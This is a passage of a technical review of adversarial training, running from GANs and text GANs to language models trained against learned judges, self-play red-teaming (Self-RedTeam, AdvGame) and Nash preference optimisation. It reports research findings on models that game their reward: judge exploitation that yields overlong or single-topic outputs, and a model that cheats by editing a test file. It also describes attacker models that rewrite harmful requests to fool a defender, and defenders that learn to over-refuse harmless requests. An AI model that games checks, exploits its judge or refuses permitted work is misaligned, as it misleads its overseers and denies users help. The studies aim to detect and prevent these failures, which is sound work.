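| relativistic | R₁ | training diverged |
| ordinary | R₁ and R₂ | 693 |
| relativistic | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 |

In theory, R₁ alone is enough to stabilize training near a solution, but these runs started far from one. R₁ penalizes the discriminator's slope only at real images, so early in training it does little to control the slope at generated images, which exploded whenever training diverged. Varying the strength of R₁ between 0.1 and 100 did not help.

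Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator. They measured image quality with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images. Lower scores are better. In short training runs, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, and removing its special features worsened the score to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network design lowered it further to 7.05. After full training with tuned settings, the rebuilt model, R3GAN, scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

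Only about 15 percent of the improvement over the stripped model came directly from the new loss, although Huang and colleagues argue that its stability made the network changes possible. As precautions, the recipe still uses low learning rates and omits momentum and normalization layers. The researchers say that ignoring such choices often makes training fail. The two networks in the face experiments had about 23 million parameters each, and the ImageNet tests went no higher than 64 × 64 pixels. R3GAN shows that a GAN can train well with few special techniques, but it does not show whether the recipe would prevent collapse at BigGAN's scale.

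### Why text was harder

An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient toward a better picture by changing pixels slightly. With text, sampling blocks that gradient, because a tiny change in the generator's weights usually leaves the sampled token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another.

de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, describe two ways around this. One replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation, which gives less noisy but biased gradients. The other, REINFORCE, treats the discriminator's score as a reward R and uses

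$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

This estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a generator chooses between two words with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. The gradient with respect to the first word's raw score is 0.025, but each single sample gives an estimate of either 0.5 or −0.45. The standard deviation of these estimates is 19 times the gradient, so reducing it to the size of the gradient requires averaging 361 samples. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.95 first removes the noise in this example. Longer texts remain difficult, because a single reward for a whole sentence doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

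Training stability also depends on how the discriminator's score is converted into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn to copy expert behavior in simulated robots and simple video games. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert takes an action to how often the learner does. One common method uses log(1 + e^ℓ) as the reward. If the learner greatly overuses an action, raising ℓ from −6 to −5 increases this reward by only 0.004, while a method that uses ℓ itself increases it by 1. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to help search for better conversions and found one that made training more stable and performed better overall than the standard choices. Some failures that seem to come from the adversarial game may therefore come from the reward formula.

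### Text GANs against ordinary training

Early papers on text GANs reported better sentences than those from ordinary language models, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the comparisons were misleading. Many measured quality without diversity, so a model that repeated one good sentence could score perfectly. The comparisons also ignored temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Lower temperatures give safer but less varied text. GAN training has a similar effect, and in the paper's experiments the randomness of the generator's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

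On a synthetic task where lower scores mean better sentences, published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at the default temperature of 1, but 5.50 at 0.4. Caccia and colleagues then compared both quality and diversity over a range of temperatures. They built their own GAN from the best available techniques and tried 300 configurations of it, but only 50 of the ordinary model. The ordinary model still gave better quality at every level of diversity, on both the synthetic task and news text.

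The best GANs in this search had the smallest learning rates and a lot of ordinary training beforehand, so adversarial training changed them little. The researchers concluded that the difficulties of adversarial training outweighed the expected advantage of having the model practice on its own text instead of only on human text. The results show this for the GANs of the time on these tasks, but they do not show that every run was unstable.

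De Masson d'Autume and colleagues later trained a text GAN with no ordinary training at all. They used large batches, a reward for every word and a regularized discriminator. The model was comparable to an ordinary one on several measures of quality and diversity, but it predicted real text much less well. Its perplexity on news was 154, against 42 for the ordinary model. (A perplexity of 42 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words.)

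### TextGAIL: starting from pretrained models

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) tested whether pretrained models would help. The generator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a pretrained text classifier with 125 million. The discriminator compared each generated text with a real one. The generator learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the probability of an output. Human-written texts, which earned a fixed reward, made up 30 percent of the generator's training buffer at first and a declining share after that.

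Human judges compared TextGAIL's output with that of GPT-2 fine-tuned in the ordinary way. For story endings, they preferred TextGAIL in 60.5 percent of comparisons and the ordinary model in 23.4 percent. For sentences written around given words, they preferred TextGAIL in 59.6 percent and the ordinary model in 34.6 percent. There was no significant difference when the models wrote without a prompt. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gives more useful rewards when it can compare two responses to the same prompt.

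They also removed parts of the method one at a time on the sentence-writing task:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.9 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.9 |
| Discriminator that scores each text separately | 17.3 |
| Without PPO | 111.1 (diverged) |
| Without human-written texts | 132.6 |
| Older GAN method with pretrained models | 140.4 (diverged) |

Pretraining alone did not stabilize the game. Limiting the size of updates and supplying human text mattered much more, at least for this task and these model sizes.

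### What carries over to today's language models

*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) notes that earlier attempts at adversarial text generation were limited to small models. Several differences besides size affect how far the GAN results apply to judges co-trained with large language models.

Today's language models can usually write good text before adversarial training begins. This should help with failures that begin far from a solution, such as the early divergence with R₁ alone. It offers less protection against failures like BigGAN's, which came after the generator had become good. A pretrained discriminator may also give better rewards from the start. In TextGAIL, the trained discriminator picked the sensible ending of a story 79 percent of the time with pretraining and 51 percent, close to chance, without it.

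The KL penalty has no counterpart in the image GANs above, whose penalties acted mainly on the discriminator. It restrains the policy's total change, with a strength that depends on β, whereas PPO limits only each update and lets small changes accumulate. Against a fixed judge, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales. With β = 0.1, a response with a reward 0.01 higher than another's gains about 10 percent in relative probability. With the 0.001 used by Chi and colleagues, it gains a factor of about 22,000. A penalty that weak may slow the model's drift, but it hardly limits where training can end up.

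Discrete outputs still make the gradients noisy, although using pretrained models and comparing rewards within a group of responses can reduce the noise. R₁ and R₂ depend on how the discriminator responds to small changes in its input, so for text they would have to be applied to embeddings, and the image results don't show how well that would work. The cat-and-dog cycle doesn't require continuous outputs, so it could also occur between two styles of answer.

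BigGAN collapsed after 150,000 iterations or more, and fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter. A short run may end before a slow cycle completes or a weak instability becomes visible. It may also look stable because the model has barely changed, as with the best text GANs of Caccia and colleagues. A smooth loss curve from a short run is therefore stronger evidence of stability if the model also improved substantially.

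## Does training a language model against a learned judge oscillate or collapse?

Since late 2025, several research groups have trained language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters against judges that keep learning during the run. In many of these experiments, a measure such as the reward, the judge's accuracy or the length of the answers rises and falls, while permanent collapse is less common.

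### The shared recipe

Training starts from prompts with reference answers written by people or a stronger model. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) describes a simple version of this training called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). In each step, the generator writes out its reasoning and then an answer, several times for each prompt. The judge reads only the final answers and estimates the probability D that each one is a reference. GRPO with a KL penalty then makes answers with a high D more likely. Finally, the judge trains on reference answers and the generator's latest answers, each labeled by its source.

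The judge learns whatever separates the two sources, because its training doesn't specify what makes an answer good. The difference may be correctness, but it may also be length, formatting or a phrase that one source uses often. Bou and colleagues expect the generator to copy the superficial features first, so the judge would then have to learn deeper differences.

The conversion of D into a reward affects how noisy the updates are. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, analyzed four conversions. One is the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), which has no upper or lower limit. An answer with D = 0.5 gets a reward of 0, and one with D = 0.999 gets 6.9, so a single answer that happens to fool the judge can dominate an update. Using D itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Against the best possible judge, the generator's average reward is then

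$$\frac12 - \frac14 \sum_z \frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

where ρ is the distribution of reference answers and π the generator's. The reward reaches its maximum of ½ only when the two distributions match.

Damani and colleagues chose D for their method, VARL, which multiplies the judge's reward by 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and by 0 if it fails. If the reward were log-odds instead, its average against the best judge would never be positive, so the generator could raise its reward to 0 by failing the check.

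Limiting the reward may matter less once other safeguards are in place. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used log-odds as the reward and tested five limits on it with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on grade-school math problems was 52 to 58 percent with a limit and 58 percent without one.

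### Keeping the two sides evenly matched

A generator learns nothing from a judge that rejects all its answers with equal confidence, or from one that guesses. Chi and colleagues therefore begin their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), with a warm-up. The judge starts as a copy of the student (the generator) with an extra output for the score. During one pass through 200,000 examples, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers and the judge learns to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial passes follow.

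Chi and colleagues tested the warm-up on a 7-billion-parameter student, with GPT-4o scoring its answers. The student scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 50.8 after GAD. Without the student's warm-up, GAD scored 49.7, which they attribute to the judge being able to recognize the student's answers too easily. Without the judge's warm-up, it scored 49.0 because the judge's feedback contained too little information. In both cases they describe a weak training signal, not cycling or divergence.

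After the warm-up, an update gate keeps the judge and generator balanced by pausing the judge's training when its accuracy is too high. Damani and colleagues train the judge alone for 20 steps, then update it only while its accuracy on the newest answers is below 80 percent. Bou and colleagues use a running average of the judge's accuracy, usually with a threshold of 75 percent. The judge trains again after at most 50 skipped updates, whatever its accuracy, so that it keeps up with changes in the generator.

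Fanconi and colleagues worried that a judge updated once per generator step might fall behind, so they updated it three times per step, after a warm-up of 250 steps. Theory offers some support for a fast adversary, because a model that always faces the worst case approximately descends the worst-case loss. But a judge near its best response may score every generated answer close to zero. A gate is meant to prevent this by leaving the inner maximization unfinished.

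Results also differ on how large the judge should be. Chi and colleagues got their best results with a judge the same size as the student. When they gave a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter judge, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Bou and colleagues found that larger judges consistently learned better rewards. On Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle that the model answers by editing a small program, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator reached 72 percent of the maximum reward with a judge of its own size and 88 percent with a 32-billion-parameter judge, compared with 86 percent when trained on the exact checker. Smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse as training went on. The gate may explain why a much larger judge didn't overwhelm the generator, but the tasks also differ, and neither study isolates the gate's effect.

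### Letting the judge call a tie

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one model as both policy and critic, using a method called RARO. The policy answers questions, and the critic tries to recognize an expert's answers, reasoning in writing before each verdict. In the basic version, the critic sees one answer at a time and labels it "expert" or "policy". The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic labels its answer "expert" and 0 otherwise.

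This reward becomes noise as the policy improves. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the critic's judgments are no better than chance, so about half of the policy's answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, regardless of quality. GRPO then makes the first group more likely and the second less likely.

RARO instead shows the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and lets it call a tie. On math problems, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy. A random guess gets 0.5 on average, so the critic does better by calling a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55 percent. The policy gets 0.6 for a tie. If all its answers to a question tie, their rewards are equal and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged, which is better than updating it on random verdicts. After about 150 steps, the critic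 called a tie in about 70 percent of comparisons.

Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and DeepMath, a collection of varied math problems:

| Version | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives verdicts without reasoning | 35.9 |
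| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

For comparison, the model scored 29.6 percent before training, 35.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers and 50.9 percent after reinforcement learning with an exact checker. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, which reflects the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs. The two smallest drops could therefore be due to chance. The other three are larger, and the training curves show what went wrong in each case. When the critic judged one answer at a time, the policy's reward became much noisier. When the critic gave verdicts without reasoning, it rated every comparison a tie and the policy stopped learning.

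The exact size of the tie rewards had little effect on validation accuracy, which stayed between 40.2 and 42.0 percent as the critic's reward ranged from 0.52 to 0.60 and the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6.

### Replay buffers and cycling

Removing the replay buffer produced the clearest case of cycling. The policy rotated through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing widely, and eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie.

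That final state sustains itself. If every comparison is a tie, every policy answer receives a reward of 0.6 and every verdict receives 0.55, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from in either role. The run started failing when it began to cycle, and it ended with no training signal. The 35.4 percent in the table comes from the checkpoint with the best validation result, so it probably predates the collapse.

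A buffer can stop the cycle in the earlier example of a GAN that alternates between cats and dogs. Suppose the generator has just switched to drawing only dogs, but half of the judge's generated examples come from a buffer full of old cats. The generated examples are then half cats and half dogs, like the real images, so the best judge gives both animals ½. The generator gains nothing by switching back to cats. But the mode collapse remains, because the generator gets no push toward a proper mixture until dogs outnumber cats among the judge's generated examples.

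The studies fill their buffers differently. Cai and colleagues keep all past answers and draw half of the critic's examples from them. Fanconi and colleagues keep the 50 most recent batches. Damani and colleagues use two buffers, one for the newest answers and one for a random sample of the whole run, and draw equally from both. They store only answers that pass the automatic check, because the judge's score has no effect on the others.

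Damani and colleagues describe cycling and forgetting by the judge as common failures of adversarial training, and they use buffers to try to reduce both. But the direct test of removing a buffer used RARO's 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Oscillation with the safeguards in place

With all its components, RARO trained steadily on math, with stable rewards for both roles and growing accuracy and response length. At 7 billion parameters, it reached 57.5 percent on DeepMath, compared with 49.3 percent for the best alternative without a checker.

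Training was less stable on poetry. The 7-billion-parameter model learned from about 40,000 published poems, and the policy and critic rewards both oscillated, as did the validation reward, although it rose overall. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's poems to the published ones in 25 percent of comparisons, up from 1.2 percent before training. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect real ambiguity, because several styles can be equally good. The tie reward may also have contributed. For poetry, they set the critic's reward for calling a tie to 0.5, exactly what a guess earns on average, so a critic that couldn't tell the poems apart had no incentive to call a tie.

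Performance can decline during such a run for reasons other than the judge. On an arithmetic puzzle, RARO's accuracy was lower with a 3-billion-parameter model (49.7 percent) than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one (54.4 percent), and it declined as training continued. Training with an exact checker instead of a learned judge showed the same pattern, with 53.5 percent for the larger model and 57.7 percent for the smaller one.

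In the largest experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter generator against a 235-billion-parameter judge. The generator had to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. Besides the gate, this run used a replay buffer of the last 500 batches, which supplied a third of the judge's training examples along with their matching references.

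It also used an averaged judge. One copy of the judge trained normally, while a second copy supplied the rewards and moved 0.5 percent of the way toward the first at each update. At that rate, the second copy takes about 140 updates to close half of a gap between them. Averaging prevents sudden changes in the reward, but it also delays the penalty when the generator finds a new way to exploit the judge. Because the run used the averaged judge and the buffer together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

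Even with these safeguards, the judge's accuracy on the latest abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered. Bou and colleagues observed a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 14-billion-parameter judge. They attribute it to a cycle in which the generator finds a feature that fools the judge, which raises the reward, and the judge then learns to discount that feature.

To find out whether the abstracts were really improving, Bou and colleagues showed pairs of real and generated abstracts to five other language models and to biomedical scientists. The fooling rate is the share of pairs in which the evaluator mistakes the real abstract for the generated one, so 50 percent means the evaluator can't tell them apart. For the language models, it rose from at most 4 percent before training to about 35 percent at the final checkpoint, with large drops along the way. For the scientists,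 it rose from 44 to 55 percent, but the margin of error is about 9 points, so that gain is uncertain. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the method "faces stability challenges associated with adversarial co-training", and note that it repeatedly recovered.

These swings differ from the cycling that RARO showed without its buffer. The judge remained accurate on old abstracts from the buffer, so returning to an old trick would not have worked. It stayed accurate partly because it trained on those same abstracts, which is the buffer's purpose. The model also fooled outside evaluators more often as training went on, which pure cycling would not produce. The drops still matter in practice, because a run that stops during one leaves a worse model.

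### Frozen judges

Freezing the judge gives the generator a fixed target, so the objective is no longer min-max. In BigGAN, the generator quickly exploited a frozen discriminator, and language models have done the same with a frozen judge.

Chi and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a frozen judge and a co-trained one. For the frozen judge, they warmed up a student as usual, held it fixed while the judge trained on its answers for two passes, and then froze the judge and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330. With a co-trained judge, they saw no reward hacking. They describe this run as stable over thousands of steps, but only roughly 1,600 of its approximately 2,400 steps were adversarial, and the rest were warm-up.

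Answers also grew longer in the co-trained runs, but by much less. The 14-billion-parameter student's average answer length on the main test set rose from 322 to 439 tokens, moving away from the teacher's average while the student's score improved. Chi and colleagues also required an acceptable length when they chose which checkpoint to report.

Bou and colleagues saw a more extreme failure. They asked an 8-billion-parameter generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, while all the reference abstracts were biomedical. In one run, the judge was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared one real abstract with one generated abstract and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The generator earned a reward of 1 if the judge mistook the generated abstract for the real one. The reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about Pacific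 oysters exposed to microplastics, a topic outside the biomedical field, though their wording differed.

With a co-trained 14-billion-parameter judge, nearly all abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell at first and then recovered to about its starting level. But the two runs differ in more than whether the judge was frozen. The co-trained judge also learned from thousands of reference abstracts, scored each abstract separately and gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The result shows that this frozen judge was easy to exploit, but it doesn't measure the effect of freezing alone.

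A fixed automatic checker can fail in the same way. Damani and colleagues used a version of Countdown-Code in which the model can cheat by editing the test file. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the checker alone cheated in more than 96 percent of cases, with or without a KL penalty. VARL adds a judge that compares the model's submissions with demonstrations, 90 percent of which were honest. With the judge, cheating increased around step 30 and then fell, ending at about 1 percent. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the judge learned to treat it as a sign of the model's own work. Continued training against the judge thus corrected a failure that persisted under the fixed checker.

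### What the judge reads and scores

A judge that keeps learning can still cause oscillation if it relies on a superficial feature. Damani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories. In one version, the judge read the full text and relied heavily on its length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely. This resembles the overshooting in the Dirac-GAN, with story length in place of the generator's single number.

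They fixed this by having another language model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and showing the judge only the summary. Training became more stable and the reward rose. They report that such engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

Fanconi and colleagues trained models against a judge that reads the reasoning as well as the answer and can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. All three versions used a replay buffer, warm-up, extra judge updates and limits on the reward, but scoring every token still failed seriously. On grade-school math, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8 percent accuracy with one score at the end, 78.8 percent with a score every fifteen tokens and 38.4 percent with a score for every token, compared with 70.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

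They attribute the failure to the judge's mistakes about individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. The failure didn't affect every model equally. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 89.6 percent with a score for every token and 90.4 percent with a single score at the end. A single score at the end was best in seven of the nine combinations of model and task.

Some of their training curves also show why judge accuracy can mislead. In several runs, the judge's accuracy fell or the reward rose because the generator had learned to satisfy the judge, but the model did not answer more questions correctly. A fall toward 50 percent, which the theory of GANs predicts when the generator matches the references, therefore does not prove that it has.

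The labels used to train the judge also matter. Fanconi and colleagues label a generated solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and they add expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56 percent on grade-school math when they labeled solutions by answer agreement, but 31 percent when they labeled them only by source. Source labels alone worked better for Bou and colleagues, whose judge never saw the reasoning and so had fewer stylistic differences to use.

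### Where runs oscillated and where they collapsed

| Study and task | Generator size | Failure seen | Stabilizer or change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, chat | 3 to 14 billion | Frozen judge: reward hacking after about 300 steps | Warm-up, judge updated throughout | No reward hacking in about 1,600 adversarial steps |
| Cai and colleagues, math | 1.5 billion | No buffer: cycling, then constant ties | Replay buffer | Steady training |
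| Cai and colleagues, poetry | 7 billion | Oscillating rewards | Buffer and tie option already in use | Improvement despite oscillation |
| Damani and colleagues, stories | 8 billion | Oscillating story length | Judge reads summaries | More stable, higher reward |
| Fanconi and colleagues, math | 7 billion | Score for every token: 38.4 percent accuracy | One score at the end | 85.8 percent accuracy |
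| Bou and colleagues, research abstracts | 8 billion | Frozen judge: 125 of 128 outputs on one theme | Co-trained judge | Sawtooth, but diversity recovered |
| Bou and colleagues, grant abstracts | 32 billion | Judge accuracy and fooling rates fall and recover | Gate, buffer and averaged judge already in use | Improvement despite oscillation |

Oscillation is a problem at large language model scale, and the usual safeguards don't remove it. Lasting collapse appears mostly in runs with a frozen judge or without a stabilizer. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter model of Fanconi and colleagues, which failed with several stabilizers in place.

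These results can't show how often such training collapses. Each paper introduces a method and mainly reports settings that worked, sometimes after considerable engineering. Settings that failed early are less likely to be published, and most results come from one run per setting.

Task type seems to predict oscillation better than model size does. RARO was steady on math but oscillated on poetry, and Bou and colleagues saw their sawtooth patterns when the generator wrote abstracts. Their experiments with exact answers include some of the longest runs, up to 15,000 steps for an 8-billion-parameter model that converted chemical notation into formulas. That model reached 82 percent accuracy when trained against a 32-billion-parameter judge, compared with 68 percent when trained on the exact checker.

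The multiplication results suggest a reason for the difference. A generator with 0.6 billion parameters learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 95 percent accuracy, and the judge's accuracy fell close to 50 percent. A correct product is identical to the reference answer, so no later version of the judge can learn to reject it. A poem or an abstract can always differ from the references in some way, so the judge can keep finding new features to penalize and the generator has to keep changing.

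## What happens when language models are trained as opponents of each other?

Besides judges, which only score what the other side writes, researchers have trained language models against attackers that write prompts, rivals that answer the same question, and proposers that set problems. The clearest collapses have occurred in games between a proposer and a solver, but those games are not strictly min-max.

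### One model that attacks itself

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender without changing the request's intent. The defender then responds, and a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier labels the result. The defender wins by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

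The objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ r(y_A, y_D) \big]$$

where the attacker π_A writes the prompt y_A, the defender π_D writes the response y_D, and r scores the pair.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a saddle point the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The defender can score 0 by always refusing, so its average score at a saddle point must be at least 0. If some prompt gave a score below that average, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so no prompt can score below 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches a saddle point. The training rewards also aren't exactly zero-sum, because they include bonuses for correct formatting and for preserving the intent of the request.

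The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. In training curves averaged over three runs, the defender did poorly at first and then improved steadily while the attacker's success declined. On one set of adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74 percent of the time before self-play training and 37 percent after it. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks gave harmful answers 51 percent of the time. Self-play therefore helped, but a 37 percent rate is far from the safety that the theorem guarantees at a saddle point.

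An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender collapsed. Its prompts became steadily less diverse, and 86.3 percent of them ended up using the same tactic, even though they started from different requests. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of prompts. The generator that kept writing about oysters for a frozen judge collapsed in a similar way, by exploiting one weakness of a fixed opponent.

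The 14-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions fell from 37 to 21 percent with self-play and to 23 percent with the fixed attacks, so the learning opponent was probably not the cause. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers restored the win rate to 38 percent. The safety figures above come from versions with this addition.

### Two models without a zero-sum reward

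In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and the defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe as a defender, and that sharing weights mixes up the two goals, so that the attacker may, for example, learn to refuse to attack. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender of 7 or 8 billion parameters at the same time.

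AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward, because it gives the attacker an easy way to win. If a prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has neither helped with a harmless request nor properly declined a harmful one, so a zero-sum attacker gets full reward. In AdvGame, the attacker instead succeeds when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so gibberish helps neither side. AdvGame is therefore adversarial but not strictly min-max, like a GAN whose generator maximizes log D.

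In the main version, a judge compares two responses and the model learns to make the preferred one more likely. Copies of the two models, whose weights are moving averages of the originals, generate the training prompts and responses. These copies change more smoothly than the models being trained. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender when Paulus and colleagues changed parts of the method.

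| Version | HarmBench (percent) | WildJailbreak (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker doesn't learn better attacks | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores each response alone | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| No moving averages | 19.9 | 49.5 |

The GRPO version was unstable, with rewards that fluctuated strongly during training and a decline in the defender's reward on validation prompts. The main version had smooth curves for both players. GRPO may not be the only cause, however, because that version also used a judge that scores each response in isolation, and this change by itself raised the HarmBench figure almost as much. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning and rewards might fix the problem.

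With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO failed differently: the defender learned to refuse too much. Attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded only 1.5 percent of the time, but the defender answered only 46 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, down from 99 percent before training. A low attack success rate can therefore hide excessive refusal. The main version also answered fewer of these harmless requests after training, falling to 70 percent.

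On these benchmarks, the learning attacker mattered less than the moving averages or the kind of judge. It roughly halved the success rate on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench.

Cycling should be less likely in both safety games than in the product game because the defender sees the prompt before it responds. Paulus and colleagues analyze an idealized defender that can choose its response to each prompt separately. Its best response to a prompt then doesn't depend on how often the attacker uses that prompt, so the defender has no reason to change its responses when the attacker shifts to different prompts. With KL penalties, this idealized game has a unique equilibrium. In a real network, the same weights produce all the responses, so learning to resist new attacks can weaken the defense against old ones, which makes cycling possible again.

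Testing each defender against attackers saved earlier in the run could show whether it has forgotten older attacks. A reward measured only against the current attacker can't show this. The improvements on fixed benchmarks are some evidence against severe forgetting, but those benchmarks don't contain the attackers' earlier prompts.

### Competing for preferences

Training on human feedback usually assumes that each response has a single quality score, and that people tend to prefer the response with the higher score. No set of scores can represent circular preferences, which can arise when raters disagree. If a third of the raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

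*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the scores with a preference model 𝒫, which gives the probability that people prefer one response to another. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a model's rule for choosing responses, that holds up against every rival policy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a true min-max objective. Because the game is symmetric, a solution wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, on average. In the example, the solution gives each answer a third of the time.

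Plain self-play trains the policy against its current self. If a, b and c are the probabilities of the three answers, A wins against the current policy with probability

$$\frac12 a + \frac23 b + \frac13 c = \frac12 + \frac{b-c}{6}$$

The corresponding terms for B and C are (c − a)/6 and (a − b)/6. A policy that mostly answers A therefore makes C more successful. As C becomes common, B becomes more successful, and as B becomes common, A becomes more successful again.

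With the exponentiated-gradient update, each answer's probability grows or shrinks according to how often it wins. The three terms above add up to zero, so in continuous time the product abc stays constant. That product is largest when all three probabilities are equal, so the policy circles this even mixture without getting closer. Finite steps make abc shrink, so the policy spirals outward. With a step size of 1, a small deviation takes about 65 steps to complete a turn and grows by about 35 percent per turn.

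The average policy over many small steps is still hard to beat, but the final policy may not be. If training stops when the policy answers A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, a rival that always answers C wins about 62 percent of the comparisons.

A KL penalty can stop the spiral. In this example, a penalty of strength 0.01 toward the even mixture makes a small deviation shrink by about 30 percent per turn. But a language model's reference policy is unlikely to be the solution, so the penalty also moves the point where training settles. If preferences aren't circular and one answer beats all the others, self-play makes that answer more common and there is no cycle to damp.

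### What preference experiments measured

Much of this research tries to make the last policy converge, not only the average. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduces Nash-MD, which trains the policy against a mixture of its current and initial versions. The paper proves that the last policy converges to the solution of the KL-penalized game, but only for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every response, unlike neural networks. The paper also tests neural network versions of the method on text summarization.

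Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the problem directly in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, but not in a language model. When they applied standard reinforcement learning methods to Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, the last policy stayed poor. They also plotted the exponentiated-gradient update circling the solution of a small game. Their remedy adds a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one, which keeps the penalty from permanently shifting the solution.

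Wang and colleagues then applied the method to language models. After three rounds of self-play, a 2-billion-parameter model's responses to safety prompts beat those of the starting model in 79.5 percent of comparisons, up from 51.8 percent after the first round. Training without self-play produced a win rate of only 30.1 percent, with more than half of the comparisons tied, which they attribute to overfitting to a fixed opponent. An 8-billion-parameter model's average on a set of general benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

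These results show improvement without obvious instability, but they don't test for cycling. A policy can beat the starting model by a growing margin and still lose to one of its own intermediate versions. A direct test would compare every pair of saved versions and look for circular results. Three or four rounds may also be too few to complete a cycle.

Other methods leave a similar gap between the theory and the language model tests. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use extragradient steps and prove that the last policy converges quickly in the game with a KL penalty. In their language model tests, they compared methods by how often each one's responses won after the same number of passes through the data. The results are evidence that EGPO works well, but win rates don't show whether the other methods were circling.

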